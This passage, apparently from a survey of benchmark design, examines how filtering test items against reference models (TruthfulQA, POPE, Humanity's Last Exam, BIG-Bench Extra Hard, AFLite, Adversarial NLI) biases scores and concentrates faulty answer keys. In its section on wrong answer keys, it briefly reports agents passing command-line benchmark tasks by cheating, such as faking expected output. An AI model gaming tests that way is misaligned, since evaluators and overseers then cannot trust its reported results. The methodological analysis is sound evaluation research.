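| GPT-3 350M | 29 | 38 | 9 |
| GPT-J 6B | 24 | 29 | 5 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 29 | 30 | 1 |
| UnifiedQA 2.8B | 40 | 38 | −2 |

With this many questions, the margin of error on each gap is around six points. GPT-3's 14-point gap is well outside that margin, while the gaps for the three models from other families are within it. If the filtered questions were just harder, the other models should have lost about as much on them as GPT-3 did. Most of GPT-3's loss therefore seems to be specific to the reference model. Models related to the reference model may also do worse on the filtered questions, since the smallest GPT-3 has a nine-point gap, though the two sizes in between show little sign of this.

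The gap between the filtered questions and the others also depended on the prompt. Lin and colleagues filtered with a standard question-and-answer prompt. With five other prompts, the same 175-billion-parameter model had a gap of between 2 and 8 points. The gap was smallest with a prompt that told the model to decline to comment unless it was certain, which raised its score to 58 on the filtered questions and 60 on the others. The questions had been filtered against a combination of a model and a prompt, and changing the prompt removed at least six points of the gap.

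Lin and colleagues wrote the unfiltered questions expecting models to fail, so these questions are not a random sample and can't show whether the benchmark is hard because of misconceptions or because of a quirk of phrasing. They tested this separately by changing one to three words in each question so that it no longer touched on a misconception. For example, GPT-3 falsely answered that fortune cookies originated in China, but correctly answered that chocolate chip cookies originated in the United States. Larger models were generally less truthful on the original questions but more truthful on these matched controls. In a second experiment, paraphrasing the questions did not change the scores much. These two results make it unlikely that sentence structure explains most of the failures, though Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they could not as easily rule out weaknesses related to meaning.

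The best system at release, GPT-3 with the cautious prompt, gave true answers to 58% of all the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant. Later additions to the paper report better results for four newer systems. The best of these was WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 with a web browser. These results also combine the filtered and unfiltered questions, so readers can't tell whether the newer systems improved equally on both.

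### POPE: hard questions chosen without a reference model

Models that describe pictures sometimes mention objects that aren't there. POPE, which Li, Du and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, measures this with questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" It uses 500 photographs from MSCOCO, a collection in which people have labelled the objects, and asks six questions about each. Three concern objects that are present and three concern absent ones. There are three versions of the test, each with 3,000 questions, and they differ in how they choose the absent objects:

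- The random version draws them at random from the objects not in the picture.
- The popular version takes the three objects that are most common in the whole collection but absent from this picture.
- The adversarial version takes the absent objects that most often appear together with the objects in this picture, such as a keyboard when there is a laptop and a mouse.

The adversarial version chooses its questions using only the collection's labels, so despite its name, it contains no items selected because a model failed on them. Li and colleagues did get the idea from models' mistakes. They had found that, for four models, about half of the objects each model invented were among the ten most common in MSCOCO. They attributed this to training on instructions built largely on MSCOCO, from which the models had learned which objects are common and which appear together. They turned that explanation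 into a sampling rule instead of collecting the failed questions, so every later model is tested on equal terms.

Accuracy on POPE averages over present and absent objects. The change between versions is clearer in the share of absent objects that a model reports as present, which can be calculated from the published accuracy and recall.

| Model and measure | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
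| InstructBLIP, accuracy | 88.7% | 81.4% | 74.4% |
| InstructBLIP, false "yes" | 16% | 31% | 45% |
| MiniGPT-4, accuracy | 77.8% | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| MiniGPT-4, false "yes" | 27% | 46% | 50% |
| LLaVA, accuracy | 54.4% | 52.4% | 50.8% |
| LLaVA, false "yes" | 91% | 95% | 98% |

The random version measures how often a model claims to see an arbitrary absent object. The increase from the random to the popular version reflects a bias towards common objects, and the adversarial score reflects a bias towards objects that fit the scene. InstructBLIP's false claims increase by about 15 points from random to popular and 13 from popular to adversarial. MiniGPT-4's increase by 19 and then only 4, so its false claims seem to depend mainly on how common an object is. But the two biases overlap. Chairs, for example, are common and also fit many indoor scenes, so the difference between the popular and adversarial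 scores doesn't measure the effect of context alone.

LLaVA has the smallest drop in accuracy of the three, but only because it answers "yes" to almost everything. MultiModal-GPT answers "yes" even more consistently and scores 50.0% on all three versions. A small gap between easy and hard items is a good sign only if accuracy on the easy items is high.

The adversarial version is also more sensitive to labelling mistakes. If annotators overlooked a fork in a dinner scene, the adversarial version is likely to include a question about forks, while random sampling would probably pick an unrelated object, such as a zebra. When Li and colleagues replaced the human labels with those of an automatic tool, InstructBLIP's accuracy fell by two points on the random version and twelve on the adversarial version. They attributed the lower scores to the tool's finer-grained labels.

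Researchers have since extended POPE to two more image collections, for a total of 27,000 questions. *Mitigating Object Hallucination via Concentric Causal Attention* (2024) describes a change to how a model processes images. The change raised F1, a measure combining precision and recall, by 5.9 to 7.7 points overall but only 3.1 to 5.0 points on the adversarial questions. A combined score would have overstated how much the method helped with objects that fit the scene. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) still uses the three versions.

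### Humanity's Last Exam: hard questions only

*Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE; Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) tests expert knowledge in more than a hundred subjects. Its questions came from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics, who competed for $500,000 in prizes. Before submitting a question, contributors had to try it on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and on two more OpenAI models if it had no image. A question with a short exact answer qualified only if every model failed it. For multiple-choice questions, one model could answer correctly, since it might have guessed.

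More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed this filter, and human reviewers cut these down to 2,500. Because a question can stump models without testing advanced knowledge, the reviewers had instructions to mark down easy questions that models happened to get wrong, including ones that were hard only because the models had no calculator. Some faulty questions still got through, and the organisers estimate that experts dispute about 15% of the answers.

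The scores at release, in early 2025, were very low. Those below are for the questions without images, which all eight models could attempt.

| Model | Used to filter questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | yes | 2.3% |
| Grok 2 | no | 3.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | yes | 4.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | yes | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | no | 6.6% |
| o1 | yes | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | no | 8.5% |
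| o3-mini (high) | no | 13.4% |

Grok 2 was not used in the filtering but scored lower than three of the four models that were, so the questions were not hard only for the models used to select them. The top three models all reason at length before they answer. Of these, o1 scored lowest and was the only one used in the filtering, but we can't tell from the table how much of its deficit the filtering caused. One could test whether o3-mini's lead over o1 is smaller on unfiltered questions about the same subjects.

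HLE has no such set, and a model's overall success rate can't be recovered from the 70,000 attempts because they aren't a fixed pool. Contributors could revise a question and try again, and the organisers encouraged this when a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning.

The models used in the filtering did not score zero, even though they had failed almost all of these questions before. Phan and colleagues attribute this to "inherent noise in model inference", so it is another case of regression to the mean. They kept such questions instead of filtering again, and they caution that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress. About 24% of HLE's questions are multiple choice with at least five options, so blind guessing on those alone could earn up to 4.8%, and half of the models in the table scored less than that.

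### BIG-Bench Extra Hard: making whole tasks harder

BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) is a collection of 23 reasoning tasks on which leading models had scored above 90%. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (BBEH; Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) replaced each task with a harder one that calls for similar skills. BBEH has 200 questions per task, except for one task with 120. The researchers kept revising each task until two reference models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and an experimental Gemini model trained to reason, both scored below 70% on it.

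Kazemi and colleagues call their approach semi-adversarial. They select tasks by the reference models' average results and keep questions that those models answer correctly, so one lucky or unlucky answer makes little difference. The reference models can still influence what counts as hard. In one BBH task, models must find the truth value of expressions such as "(not True) or False". Kazemi and colleagues first made the expressions longer, but this had little effect because the reference model was solving them with a line of Python. They then replaced some of the "True"s with true sentences, such as "The capital of Canada is Ottawa", which Python can't evaluate. They point out that if their reference model had not used code, they might have stopped at the longer expressions, and the task would have been too easy for any model that used code.

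Kazemi and colleagues write that "a fair comparison of the reference and non-reference models may not be possible", and expect the problem to disappear when newer versions of the reference models come out. They left both reference models out of their main results table, and the text gives only the reasoning model's score, 20.2%. That is higher than the scores of some models that were not used to build the benchmark, including DeepSeek-R1 (6.8%) and Gemini 2.0 Flash (9.8%), the best model without special reasoning training. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 44.8%. The benchmark was also hard for the other models, none of which passed 70% on more than a handful of the 23 tasks.

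These percentages are harmonic means over the tasks, after adding one point to each task's score to avoid dividing by zero:

H = 23 / Σ_t 1 / (a_t + 1)

where a_t is the accuracy on task t in per cent. This average punishes uneven performance severely. DeepSeek-R1's ordinary average is about 35%, and two tasks on which it scored zero are the main reason that its harmonic mean is only 6.8%. Without them, it would be 15.4%. Kazemi and colleagues found that scores below the level of guessing mostly occurred because a model ran on until its output degenerated and never gave a usable answer. R1's low overall score thus says as much about its handling of long problems as about its reasoning.

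Length is also the main obstacle to treating BBH as the easy half of a paired design. On average, BBEH's inputs are about six times as long as BBH's, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers were about seven times as long. Guessing was also more likely to succeed on BBH, where eight tasks had only two possible answers. The drop from above 90% on BBH to 23.9% on BBEH, the best ordinary average for a model without special reasoning training, reflects these differences as well as the harder reasoning.

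For small models, BBEH may be too hard to be informative. *ReSyn* (2026) trained a model of about seven billion parameters on automatically generated reasoning problems and raised its accuracy on BBEH to 14.3%, a relative gain of about 27%. The model scored above chance on 9 of the 23 tasks before this training and on 11 after it. The other 12 tasks are of little use for distinguishing between small models of slightly different ability.

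### HealthBench Hard

OpenAI's HealthBench benchmark has models respond to conversations about health and uses a rubric to award or deduct points for what each response contains. Its Hard subset has 1,000 conversations chosen because they were difficult for the leading models of the time, which scored below 32% on it, according to *Medmarks* (2026). *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) reports published scores on the full benchmark of 48% for GPT-4.1 and 52% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The full set includes the hard conversations, so the difference between full and Hard scores understates how much lower models score on hard conversations than on the rest.

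More recent results often pair Hard with HealthBench Professional, a companion set. *Cura 1T* (2026) reports that Kimi-K2.6, an openly available Chinese model, scored 22.2% on Hard and 50.3% on Professional. Further training on medical material raised these scores to 36.8% and 66.2%. The gains were similar, at about 15 and 16 points, so the training did not specifically fix whatever makes the Hard conversations hard. The original model lost most of its points by omitting things the rubric required, and few by saying things it penalised.

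A longer answer has more room for required points. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), from November, therefore adjusts for length:

adjusted score = s − c × (ℓ − 2000)

where s is the original score between 0 and 1, ℓ is the length of the answer in characters, and c is 0.0000784 for Hard and 0.0000294 for Professional.

| Model (adjusted scores) | Hard | Professional |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41.2 | 59.1 |
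| Claude Opus 5 | 32.0 | 57.8 |
| KMed-31B | 25.3 | 43.1 |

On Hard, the length adjustment subtracts about 16 points from the score of KMed-31B, whose answers average about 4,100 characters, and adds about two to that of GPT-5.6-sol, whose answers average 1,700. Without the adjustment, KMed-31B would lead by roughly 42 to 39. The penalty per character is also more than two and a half times as large on Hard as on Professional, so a comparison of unadjusted scores on the two sets would partly reflect how much the models write.

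### What else differs between the subsets

Length is one of several properties that can change along with difficulty. In ARC, the answer options average 4.9 words in the Challenge Set and 3.7 in the Easy Set. The two sets also draw on exams in different proportions. Of the 525 questions from New York's Regents exams, 20% are in the Challenge Set, compared with 43% of the 155 from the Maryland School Assessment. If a model had trained on material that resembled the New York exams, the gap between its Easy and Challenge scores would widen even if it reasoned no worse.

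Of these benchmarks, POPE controls such differences best. Its versions use the same photographs, question wording and balance of yes and no answers, and differ only in the choice of absent objects. Readers can also inspect that choice, so a drop in score has few possible causes. However, POPE can detect only biases that its designers had already thought of.

When a benchmark filters questions against a model, comparing the gap between easy and hard subsets across several models is more informative than looking at one model's gap. On TruthfulQA, the gap was 14 points for GPT-3 but almost zero for GPT-2 and UnifiedQA. Without those two models, GPT-3's gap would look like a difference in difficulty. If every model had lost 14 points, the result would have been harder to interpret, because harder questions, faulty reference answers and a shared weakness all lower every model's score. A more direct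 test is to rebuild the hard subset with a different reference model, using the same question source and rules, and see which models' scores change.

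## Experiments that change the reference model

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) ran this kind of test with 18 reference models in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. From each of four existing datasets, they built one hard subset per reference model, then scored all 18 models on every subset. The models, including BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, are language models from before 2022 that researchers had to train further on each task. The pool of items and the filtering rules stayed the same, so only the reference model and chance could change how the models compared.

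### How the AFLite filter works

Phang and colleagues selected the hard items with AFLite, a filter that earlier researchers had devised to remove easy items from datasets. Their version works as follows:

1. The reference model trains on a small part of the task's training data. It then turns every training item and every test item into a list of numbers, its internal representation of that item.
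2. The filter draws 64 random subsets of the training items and trains a simple classifier on each. The classifiers see only the lists of numbers, not the text.
3. All 64 classifiers predict the answer to every test item. An item's predictability is the share of classifiers that get it right.
4. The filter removes every test item with a predictability of at least 0.75, which means that 48 or more of the 64 classifiers got it right.
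5. It also removes the most predictable training items, so that the next classifiers have fewer easy patterns to learn from, and returns to step 2. It stops when too few predictable training items remain.

One lucky guess can decide whether an item stays when a filter relies on a single answer, but rarely when it uses 64 classifiers. AFLite also keeps some items that the reference model could probably solve. For example, an item that 40 of the 64 classifiers get right has a predictability of 0.63 and stays in the hard subset. However, all 64 classifiers use the same model's representations. If those representations don't encode, say, which of two people in a story spoke first, every classifier will struggle with items that depend on it.

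### Eighteen reference models and four datasets

Two of the datasets, MNLI and SNLI, test natural language inference, in which the model decides whether a text implies a statement, contradicts it or does neither. The other two, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, consist of multiple-choice questions that require common sense.

Stronger reference models generally produced harder subsets. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test set, but no model scored above 45% on the items that remained after filtering with the strongest reference model, a large version of DeBERTa. Guessing would give about 33%. Much of the difficulty therefore transferred, since the other models' scores would have stayed almost unchanged if the remaining items were hard only for DeBERTa. Scores on the multiple-choice tasks fell less, and most models stayed far above guessing. Phang and colleagues suspect that these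 tasks were harder for the models to begin with, so the simple classifiers could identify fewer easy items.

The weakest models were an exception. On three of the datasets, they did slightly better on subsets selected with strong reference models than on subsets selected with weak ones. This may be because weak models rely on rules of thumb, such as labeling a statement as implied by a text whenever it repeats the text's words. A weak reference model would then select items that break these rules, and other weak models would fail the same items.

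The models' ranking also changed between subsets. On the multiple-choice datasets, stronger models still tended to score higher, but on MNLI and SNLI the strongest filters badly distorted the order. This could mean that filtered test sets are unreliable for comparing models. Phang and colleagues also offer a less worrying explanation, that rankings become noisy whenever models are close to guessing. After the strongest filters, the models scored between about 35% and 45% on these two datasets. If 18 models were spread evenly over that range, neighbouring scores would be about 0.6 points apart, while a score on 1,000 items has a margin of error of about three points.

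Models ranked lower on subsets that they had themselves been used to select. Almost every model fell several places from its rank on the full test set, except for those already near the bottom, and none rose. Noise doesn't explain this, because it would have moved models in the middle of the ranking up about as often as down. Phang and colleagues trained the scored models separately from those used in the filter, but started both from the same pretrained network, so the disadvantage probably comes from that network and would affect other models built on it.

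The filter also favoured items that people disagreed about. Five people had labelled each MNLI and SNLI item, and an item needed at least three matching labels to enter the dataset. Average agreement on MNLI was 88.5% for the full test set, 87.2% for the items selected with the weakest reference model and 73.2% for those selected with the strongest. Some of these items may be ambiguous or mislabelled, but a 15-point drop in human agreement can't by itself explain the best model's drop of more than 45 points. For items like these, Phang and colleagues suggest collecting more labels and scoring models on how well they predict the way people's labels are split.

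### Questions written against three models

AFLite can only choose among existing items. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) varied the reference model while people wrote new items. A writer read a Wikipedia passage, asked a question about it and highlighted the answer in the text. If the model's answer largely matched the highlighted words, the model won and the writer tried again.

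The three reference models, from weakest to strongest, were BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa. All three were trained on SQuAD, a large set of reading questions that people had written without a model. Writers produced a question that the model got wrong in 59% of attempts against BiDAF, 47% against BERT and 44% against RoBERTa. The questions that each model got wrong formed a set of 12,000.

Bartolo and colleagues then trained new copies of the models on SQuAD and tested them on all the sets. The scores below are F1 scores, which measure the word overlap between an answer and the correct one on a scale of 0 to 100.

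| Who answers | Ordinary SQuAD questions | Written against BiDAF | Written against BERT | Written against RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 70.1 | 21.3 | 17.3 | 16.8 |
| BERT | 86.9 | 60.5 | 35.9 | 28.9 |
| RoBERTa | 86.3 | 64.3 | 43.5 | 26.7 |
| People | – | 78.5 | 76.9 | 73.7 |

Questions written against stronger models were harder for both people and models, but much more so for models. From the questions written against BiDAF to those written against RoBERTa, human scores fell by about 5 points, BERT's by 32 and RoBERTa's by 38.

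The ranking of BERT and RoBERTa also depended on which one was the reference model. RoBERTa led by about 4 points on the BiDAF questions, which neither model had helped to select. It led by 8 on the questions written against BERT and trailed by 2 on those written against itself. Being the reference model thus lowered BERT's score by about 4 points relative to RoBERTa's, and RoBERTa's by about 6 relative to BERT's. These effects are small compared with the 30 or more points that both models lost. However, the two models have very similar designs, so some of what they both lost may reflect a shared weakness.

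Part of each set's difficulty was due to luck in training. By construction, the original reference models got none of the questions in their own sets exactly right. When Bartolo and colleagues retrained each model on the same data with different random seeds, the new copies got between 12% and 19% of their own set exactly right. This is regression to the mean again, but the luck is in the training run rather than in how the model happened to answer, so testing the same copy twice would not reveal it.

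The reference model also influenced what the questions tested. In samples of 100 questions, 11 of those written against BiDAF required a comparison, such as deciding which of two battles came first. Only one of those written against BERT and three of those written against RoBERTa did. Bartolo and colleagues think this is probably because BiDAF was worse at comparisons, so writers could beat it that way more often.

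### Writers assigned at random

People who are trying to fool a model may write unusual questions even when they don't succeed. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, separated the effect of trying from the effect of succeeding. They randomly assigned 741 writers to three groups. One group earned a bonus for every question that the model BERT got wrong, another for every question that the model ELECTRA got wrong, and the third worked without a model. All three groups saw passages from the same pool and wrote five questions about each.

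For each reference model, Kaushik and colleagues built three test sets from the passages on which the model had failed at least one question. The first contained ordinary questions written by the group that worked without a model. The second was a random sample of all the questions written by people trying to fool the reference model, and the third contained only questions that had fooled it. The table shows how often BERT and RoBERTa gave exactly the right answer before training on any of the new questions.

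| Reference model | Test questions | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | ordinary | 32.5% | 32.7% |
| BERT | random sample of attempts | 29.6% | 28.6% |
| BERT | successes only | 0.0% | 7.3% |
| ELECTRA | ordinary | 63.8% | 64.5% |
| ELECTRA | random sample of attempts | 56.7% | 59.1% |
| ELECTRA | successes only | 23.3% | 49.2% |

Questions written to fool a model lowered scores by only 3 to 7 points. Keeping only the questions that succeeded lowered scores much more, and the size of the drop depended on which model was tested. RoBERTa did almost as badly as BERT on the questions that had fooled BERT. But the questions that had fooled ELECTRA made RoBERTa look far better than BERT, at 49% to 23%, even though the two scored almost the same on ordinary questions about the same passages.

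ELECTRA scored 44.8% on the ordinary questions in the lower half of the table, 19 points below BERT, although it had scored slightly higher than BERT on the original validation data. Choosing passages on which ELECTRA had failed may have put it at a disadvantage even on questions that nobody had written to fool it. This doesn't always happen, since BERT showed no such disadvantage relative to RoBERTa on passages chosen because BERT had failed on them.

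### Effects on training

Researchers also train models on adversarial questions. A set of questions can be useful for training but unfair as a test, so these results need to be considered separately.

Bartolo and colleagues found that the choice of reference model made little difference to how well RoBERTa learned to answer questions like those it had previously answered incorrectly. On a test set of such questions, RoBERTa scored 22.1 after training on 10,000 ordinary questions, 39.9 after training on 10,000 questions written against the much weaker BiDAF, and 41.0 after training on questions written against RoBERTa itself. The choice mattered more for ordinary questions, where RoBERTa's score fell from 82.8 to 80.0 with the BiDAF questions and to 72.1 with the RoBERTa questions. Adding adversarial questions to the full SQuAD training set, instead of replacing ordinary ones, avoided this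 loss.

Kaushik and colleagues got less encouraging results when they tested models on a wider range of material. RoBERTa scored 6 to 10 points higher on Bartolo and colleagues' three adversarial sets when trained on questions that had fooled BERT than when trained on ordinary questions. But on 9 of 12 other reading datasets, BERT did significantly better after training on ordinary questions. Models also usually did better when trained on a random sample of all attempts to fool a model than when trained only on the successful ones. This suggests that any benefit comes mainly from how people write when they are trying to fool a model.

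Both studies collected a single round of questions. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) covered 20 rounds. The researchers had people write statements about ten passages for an inference task with no model, with a fixed reference model, or with a reference model retrained after each round on everything collected so far. Each condition produced 550 statements per round. For the test, the researchers and five other specialists wrote 1,000 statements about the same passages without a model.

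During the first four rounds, training on the statements written without a model gave the best results. By round 20, the order had reversed, and a RoBERTa model trained on the statements written against the updated reference model made 26% fewer errors on the specialists' test than one trained on the statements written without a model. Training on the statements written against the fixed reference model gave results in between.

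The reference model in this experiment was also RoBERTa, so Wallace and colleagues checked whether the data helped another model, ALBERT. Its accuracy was 83.1% after training on the statements written without a model, 84.6% with those from the fixed reference model and 85.8% with those from the updated one. ALBERT made about 16% fewer errors with the last set than with the first, so a good part of the benefit carried over, but probably not all of it. There was no clear benefit beyond the ten passages, as models trained on each of the three kinds of data performed about equally well on two established inference tests with other texts. Each adversarial statement also cost roughly twice as much to collect.

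### Arguments for and against testing on failures

*Adversarial NLI* built its test in three rounds. The reference model was BERT in the first round and a group of RoBERTa models trained with different random seeds in the second and third. For each writer's attempt in those later rounds, the system picked one of the RoBERTa models at random to keep writers from exploiting the quirks of a single model.

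Items written to fool the reference model were also hard for other models, but the reference model was at a disadvantage. RoBERTa, trained on the same two datasets as BERT, scored 47.6% on the first-round items, all of which BERT had failed. On the second and third rounds, which were written to fool RoBERTa models, the same version of RoBERTa scored 25.4% and 22.1%, while BERT scored about 29% on both. All four scores are below the 33% expected from guessing. Yet RoBERTa was four points better than BERT on ordinary MNLI items. *Adversarial NLI* concludes from the reference models' low scores that the writers had found weaknesses common to that class of model. Phang and colleagues later tested a wider range of models and found that most scored near chance on these two rounds. The largest DeBERTa models did better, and the large RoBERTa model scored clearly below chance.

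One argument for collecting items this way is that how often writers fool a model is itself a measure of the model. In the first round of *Adversarial NLI*, 18% of the writers' attempts produced an error that other people confirmed. In the second and third rounds, against stronger models, the share was 8% to 9%. If the writers and texts are comparable, a lower share indicates a better model, and the comparison doesn't depend on items chosen because one model failed them.

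In *Dynabench*, a paper on a web platform for collecting adversarial items in rounds, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) also argue that average performance is much less interesting than worst-case performance, because models in critical systems have to cope with difficult inputs from real people. A set of confirmed failures is useful for studying the worst case even if it represents no particular population.

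The experiments above provide some evidence for Bowman and Dahl's objection that a test set made of a reference model's failures omits skills the model already has. In Kaushik and colleagues' validation set of 1,130 ordinary questions, 148 began with "when", compared with 50 in an equally large set of questions that had fooled BERT. This was probably because BERT was good at finding dates and writers stopped asking for them. Bartolo and colleagues found that 57% of SQuAD questions had answers stated almost word for word in the passage, compared with 8% of the questions written to fool BiDAF.

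They also worried that a model can do well just by making different mistakes from the reference model. They add that a developer could cause this on purpose by avoiding the reference model's training data. BERT and RoBERTa's results on ELECTRA's failures show how large such differences can be, although nobody had planned them.

The objection is strongest when people rank models using only adversarial items. It is weaker against Kiela and colleagues' worst-case argument, since someone looking for dangerous failures doesn't need a representative sample of easy questions. Bowman and Dahl themselves see a role for adversarial competitions alongside an ordinary benchmark. These competitions would compare how hard it is to find valid failures for each of several systems. People would try to fool each system separately, so no model would face items selected only because another model got them wrong.

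### Filtering with small models

*Agent-RewardBench* (Men, Jin and colleagues, 2025) provides more recent evidence that difficulty can transfer, this time from small models to larger ones. The benchmark tests how well models that process text and images judge the actions of AI agents, for example on websites or in a simulated house. The model sees two possible responses at one step of a task and must choose the better one, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

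Men and colleagues started with ten pairs of responses for each task step. Three openly available models with 7 to 12 billion parameters judged every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. Their accuracy determined which pairs counted as easy, medium or hard. The other models, which had not taken part in the filtering, were also less accurate on the hard pairs. The benchmark consists mainly of medium pairs, because pairs that are too easy or too hard would not distinguish between models.

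Filtering may have lowered the final scores of the models used for it. The best models scored about 61%, while the filtering models averaged 44% and three other small models averaged 49%. But much of the gap between the two small groups comes from one filtering model, Pixtral-12B. Another, LLaVA-OneVision, scored 49%. Pixtral-12B also had the highest score of any model on judging where things are on a web page, so its low average may reflect uneven abilities more than the filter.

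Questions that are hard for a small model are not always hard for a large one, as GPT-5.6's score on the legal questions filtered against Claude Haiku 4.5 showed. Men and colleagues sorted pairs by the average accuracy of three models, so the result depends less on the quirks of any one model.

### Using several reference models or leaving them out of the ranking

Bartolo and colleagues recommend using a group of reference models, because retraining a single one changed many of its answers. Copies of one model trained with different random seeds, as in *Adversarial NLI*, reduce the influence of any single training run but share the weaknesses of the model's design. Kiela and colleagues therefore combined two models with different architectures for the fourth round of that benchmark.

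The designer then has to decide how many models must fail an item. In the earlier date example, A and B each solve 76% of the pool, but A fails the 120 date questions and B fails 120 of the other medium items. If the designer keeps only items that both models fail, every medium item disappears, leaving about 81 hard items and one or two easy ones. This rule removes failures specific to one model, but it makes the coverage problem worse. Humanity's Last Exam used a similar rule for questions with exact answers.

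If the designer instead keeps items that at least one model fails, about 400 remain, including 240 medium ones. A and B now get the same score, as they should. But a third model that also solves 76% of the pool, with no particular trouble with either type of medium item, would score about six points more than A or B on a fresh run. Using more reference models makes comparisons among them fairer, but doesn't make it fair to compare them with other models.

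Phang and colleagues suggest running AFLite with a varied group of models, or weighting items by how many reference models select them. This might make rankings more stable and spread the handicap more evenly, but it would take considerably more computation. It also wouldn't stop AFLite from disproportionately selecting items that people disagree about, because this effect was strong with every reference model except the weakest.

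The simpler remedy is to leave the reference models out of the ranking, as BIG-Bench Extra Hard did in its main results. Phang and colleagues also advise against using the reference models to measure an adversarial set's difficulty, and recommend testing a wide range of other models. Mehrbakhsh and colleagues follow the same principle in their rule about estimating difficulty from earlier techniques. For Bartolo and colleagues' questions, leaving out the reference models would mean comparing BERT and RoBERTa only on the set written against BiDAF, where RoBERTa leads by about four points.

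The ranking has to exclude close relatives of the reference model as well as the model itself. In Phang and colleagues' experiment, the filter and the scored model were separately trained copies, and the scored model still fell in the ranking. A designer who excludes only the exact version used in the filter, but ranks a successor built on the same pretrained network, would probably keep much of the bias.

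## Checking the hard items for errors, human difficulty and traces of their author

Leaving the reference models out of a ranking makes the comparison fairer, but the hard items may still be faulty. Every model can fail an item because its official answer is wrong, or because nobody could reasonably be expected to solve it. An item's wording can also let a model answer correctly without understanding the question. Finding these faults usually requires inspecting the items, which several groups have done for well-known benchmarks.

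### How selection concentrates wrong answers

Suppose that 3% of a pool of 1,000 items have a wrong answer key. Models fail 95% of these items because correct answers are marked wrong. They fail 20% of the items with correct keys. If a designer keeps only the items that models fail, 28.5 of the 30 items with wrong keys remain, along with 194 of the other 970. The share of items with wrong keys rises from 3% to about 13% (28.5 of 222.5).

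More generally, let e be the share of mislabelled items in the pool, f_w the rate at which models fail them and f_s the rate at which models fail sound items. Among the items that the designer keeps,

share of wrong keys = e × f_w / (e × f_w + (1 − e) × f_s)

This share grows as models improve, because f_s falls while f_w stays close to 100%. If the reference model failed only 5% of sound items, 37% of the kept items would have a wrong key. Keeping only items that several models fail also raises the share, because the models rarely all fail the same sound item.

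Phan and colleagues recorded 70,000 attempts at questions for Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), of which 13,000 got past the models. If 3% of the attempts had a wrong answer key and nearly all of those got past the models, they would make up about 2,000 of the 13,000, or 15%, before human review. The 3% is only an assumption, but it shows how keeping only the questions that get past the models can turn a small rate of careless mistakes into a large one.

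*From Small to Large* (2026) provides evidence of this concentration in medical questions that twelve models had answered. An auditing model, Claude Opus 5.5, judged the answer keys of 612 questions without seeing the other models' answers or results. An objection counted only if a second model, instructed to defend the published key, also rejected it. Both models rejected the key for 60 (13%) of the 445 questions on which the four leading models disagreed, at least 59 (55%) of the 107 that all twelve models had missed, and at most 6 of 60 drawn at random from those that all twelve had solved.

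Many of these questions were ambiguous rather than wrong. Of the 60 objections in the first group, only four were to a plainly wrong answer key and two to an outdated one. On 45 of the questions that every model had missed, the reviewer gave the same answer as most of the models. Doctors would have to decide whether the models were right or shared a misconception with the reviewer.

The same mechanism may help to explain why AFLite kept items that annotators disagreed about, and it would favour impossible puzzles over merely difficult ones. The filter tends to remove items that a fault makes too easy. Bercovich cites an audit of five public benchmarks for command-line agents, in which agents could pass over 15% of the tasks by cheating, for example by faking the expected output. If the reference model passes a task by cheating, the filter drops the task. The faults that remain in a hard set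 therefore mostly lower scores.

### Two audits of Humanity's Last Exam

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, noticed errors in HLE while testing an agent on its chemistry and biology questions. In 2025 it published an audit that combined human review with AI analysis and compared the official answers with published research. It concluded that about 29% of the answers in these subjects were wrong or misleading. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, HLE's expert reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and were not required to fully check its accuracy. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that passed its checks.

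HLE's organisers responded with another check and put the rate at about 18%, well below FutureHouse's figure but slightly above their own estimate of 15% for the whole benchmark.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and its explanation. Several leading models also attempted each question eight times, which showed the reviewers where models consistently disagreed with the answer key. A panel of internal experts then accepted 668 questions unchanged. Where a fault looked repairable, two independent teams proposed corrections and the panel chose between them or combined them, which produced 1,143 revised questions. The panel could not settle the remaining 689.

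The 73% figure for HLE includes questions that may not be faulty. The panel accepted a question only if it had positive evidence that the question was sound, and some revisions changed only the explanation, which doesn't affect scoring. In physics, engineering and the humanities, the reviewers marked most of the remaining questions as uncertain rather than wrong.

The table shows how the revisions changed the scores of six models on the text-only questions, averaged over five attempts. "Corrected questions" are those in which the question itself or its answer changed.

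| Model | All questions: original | All questions: revised | Corrected questions: original | Corrected questions: revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

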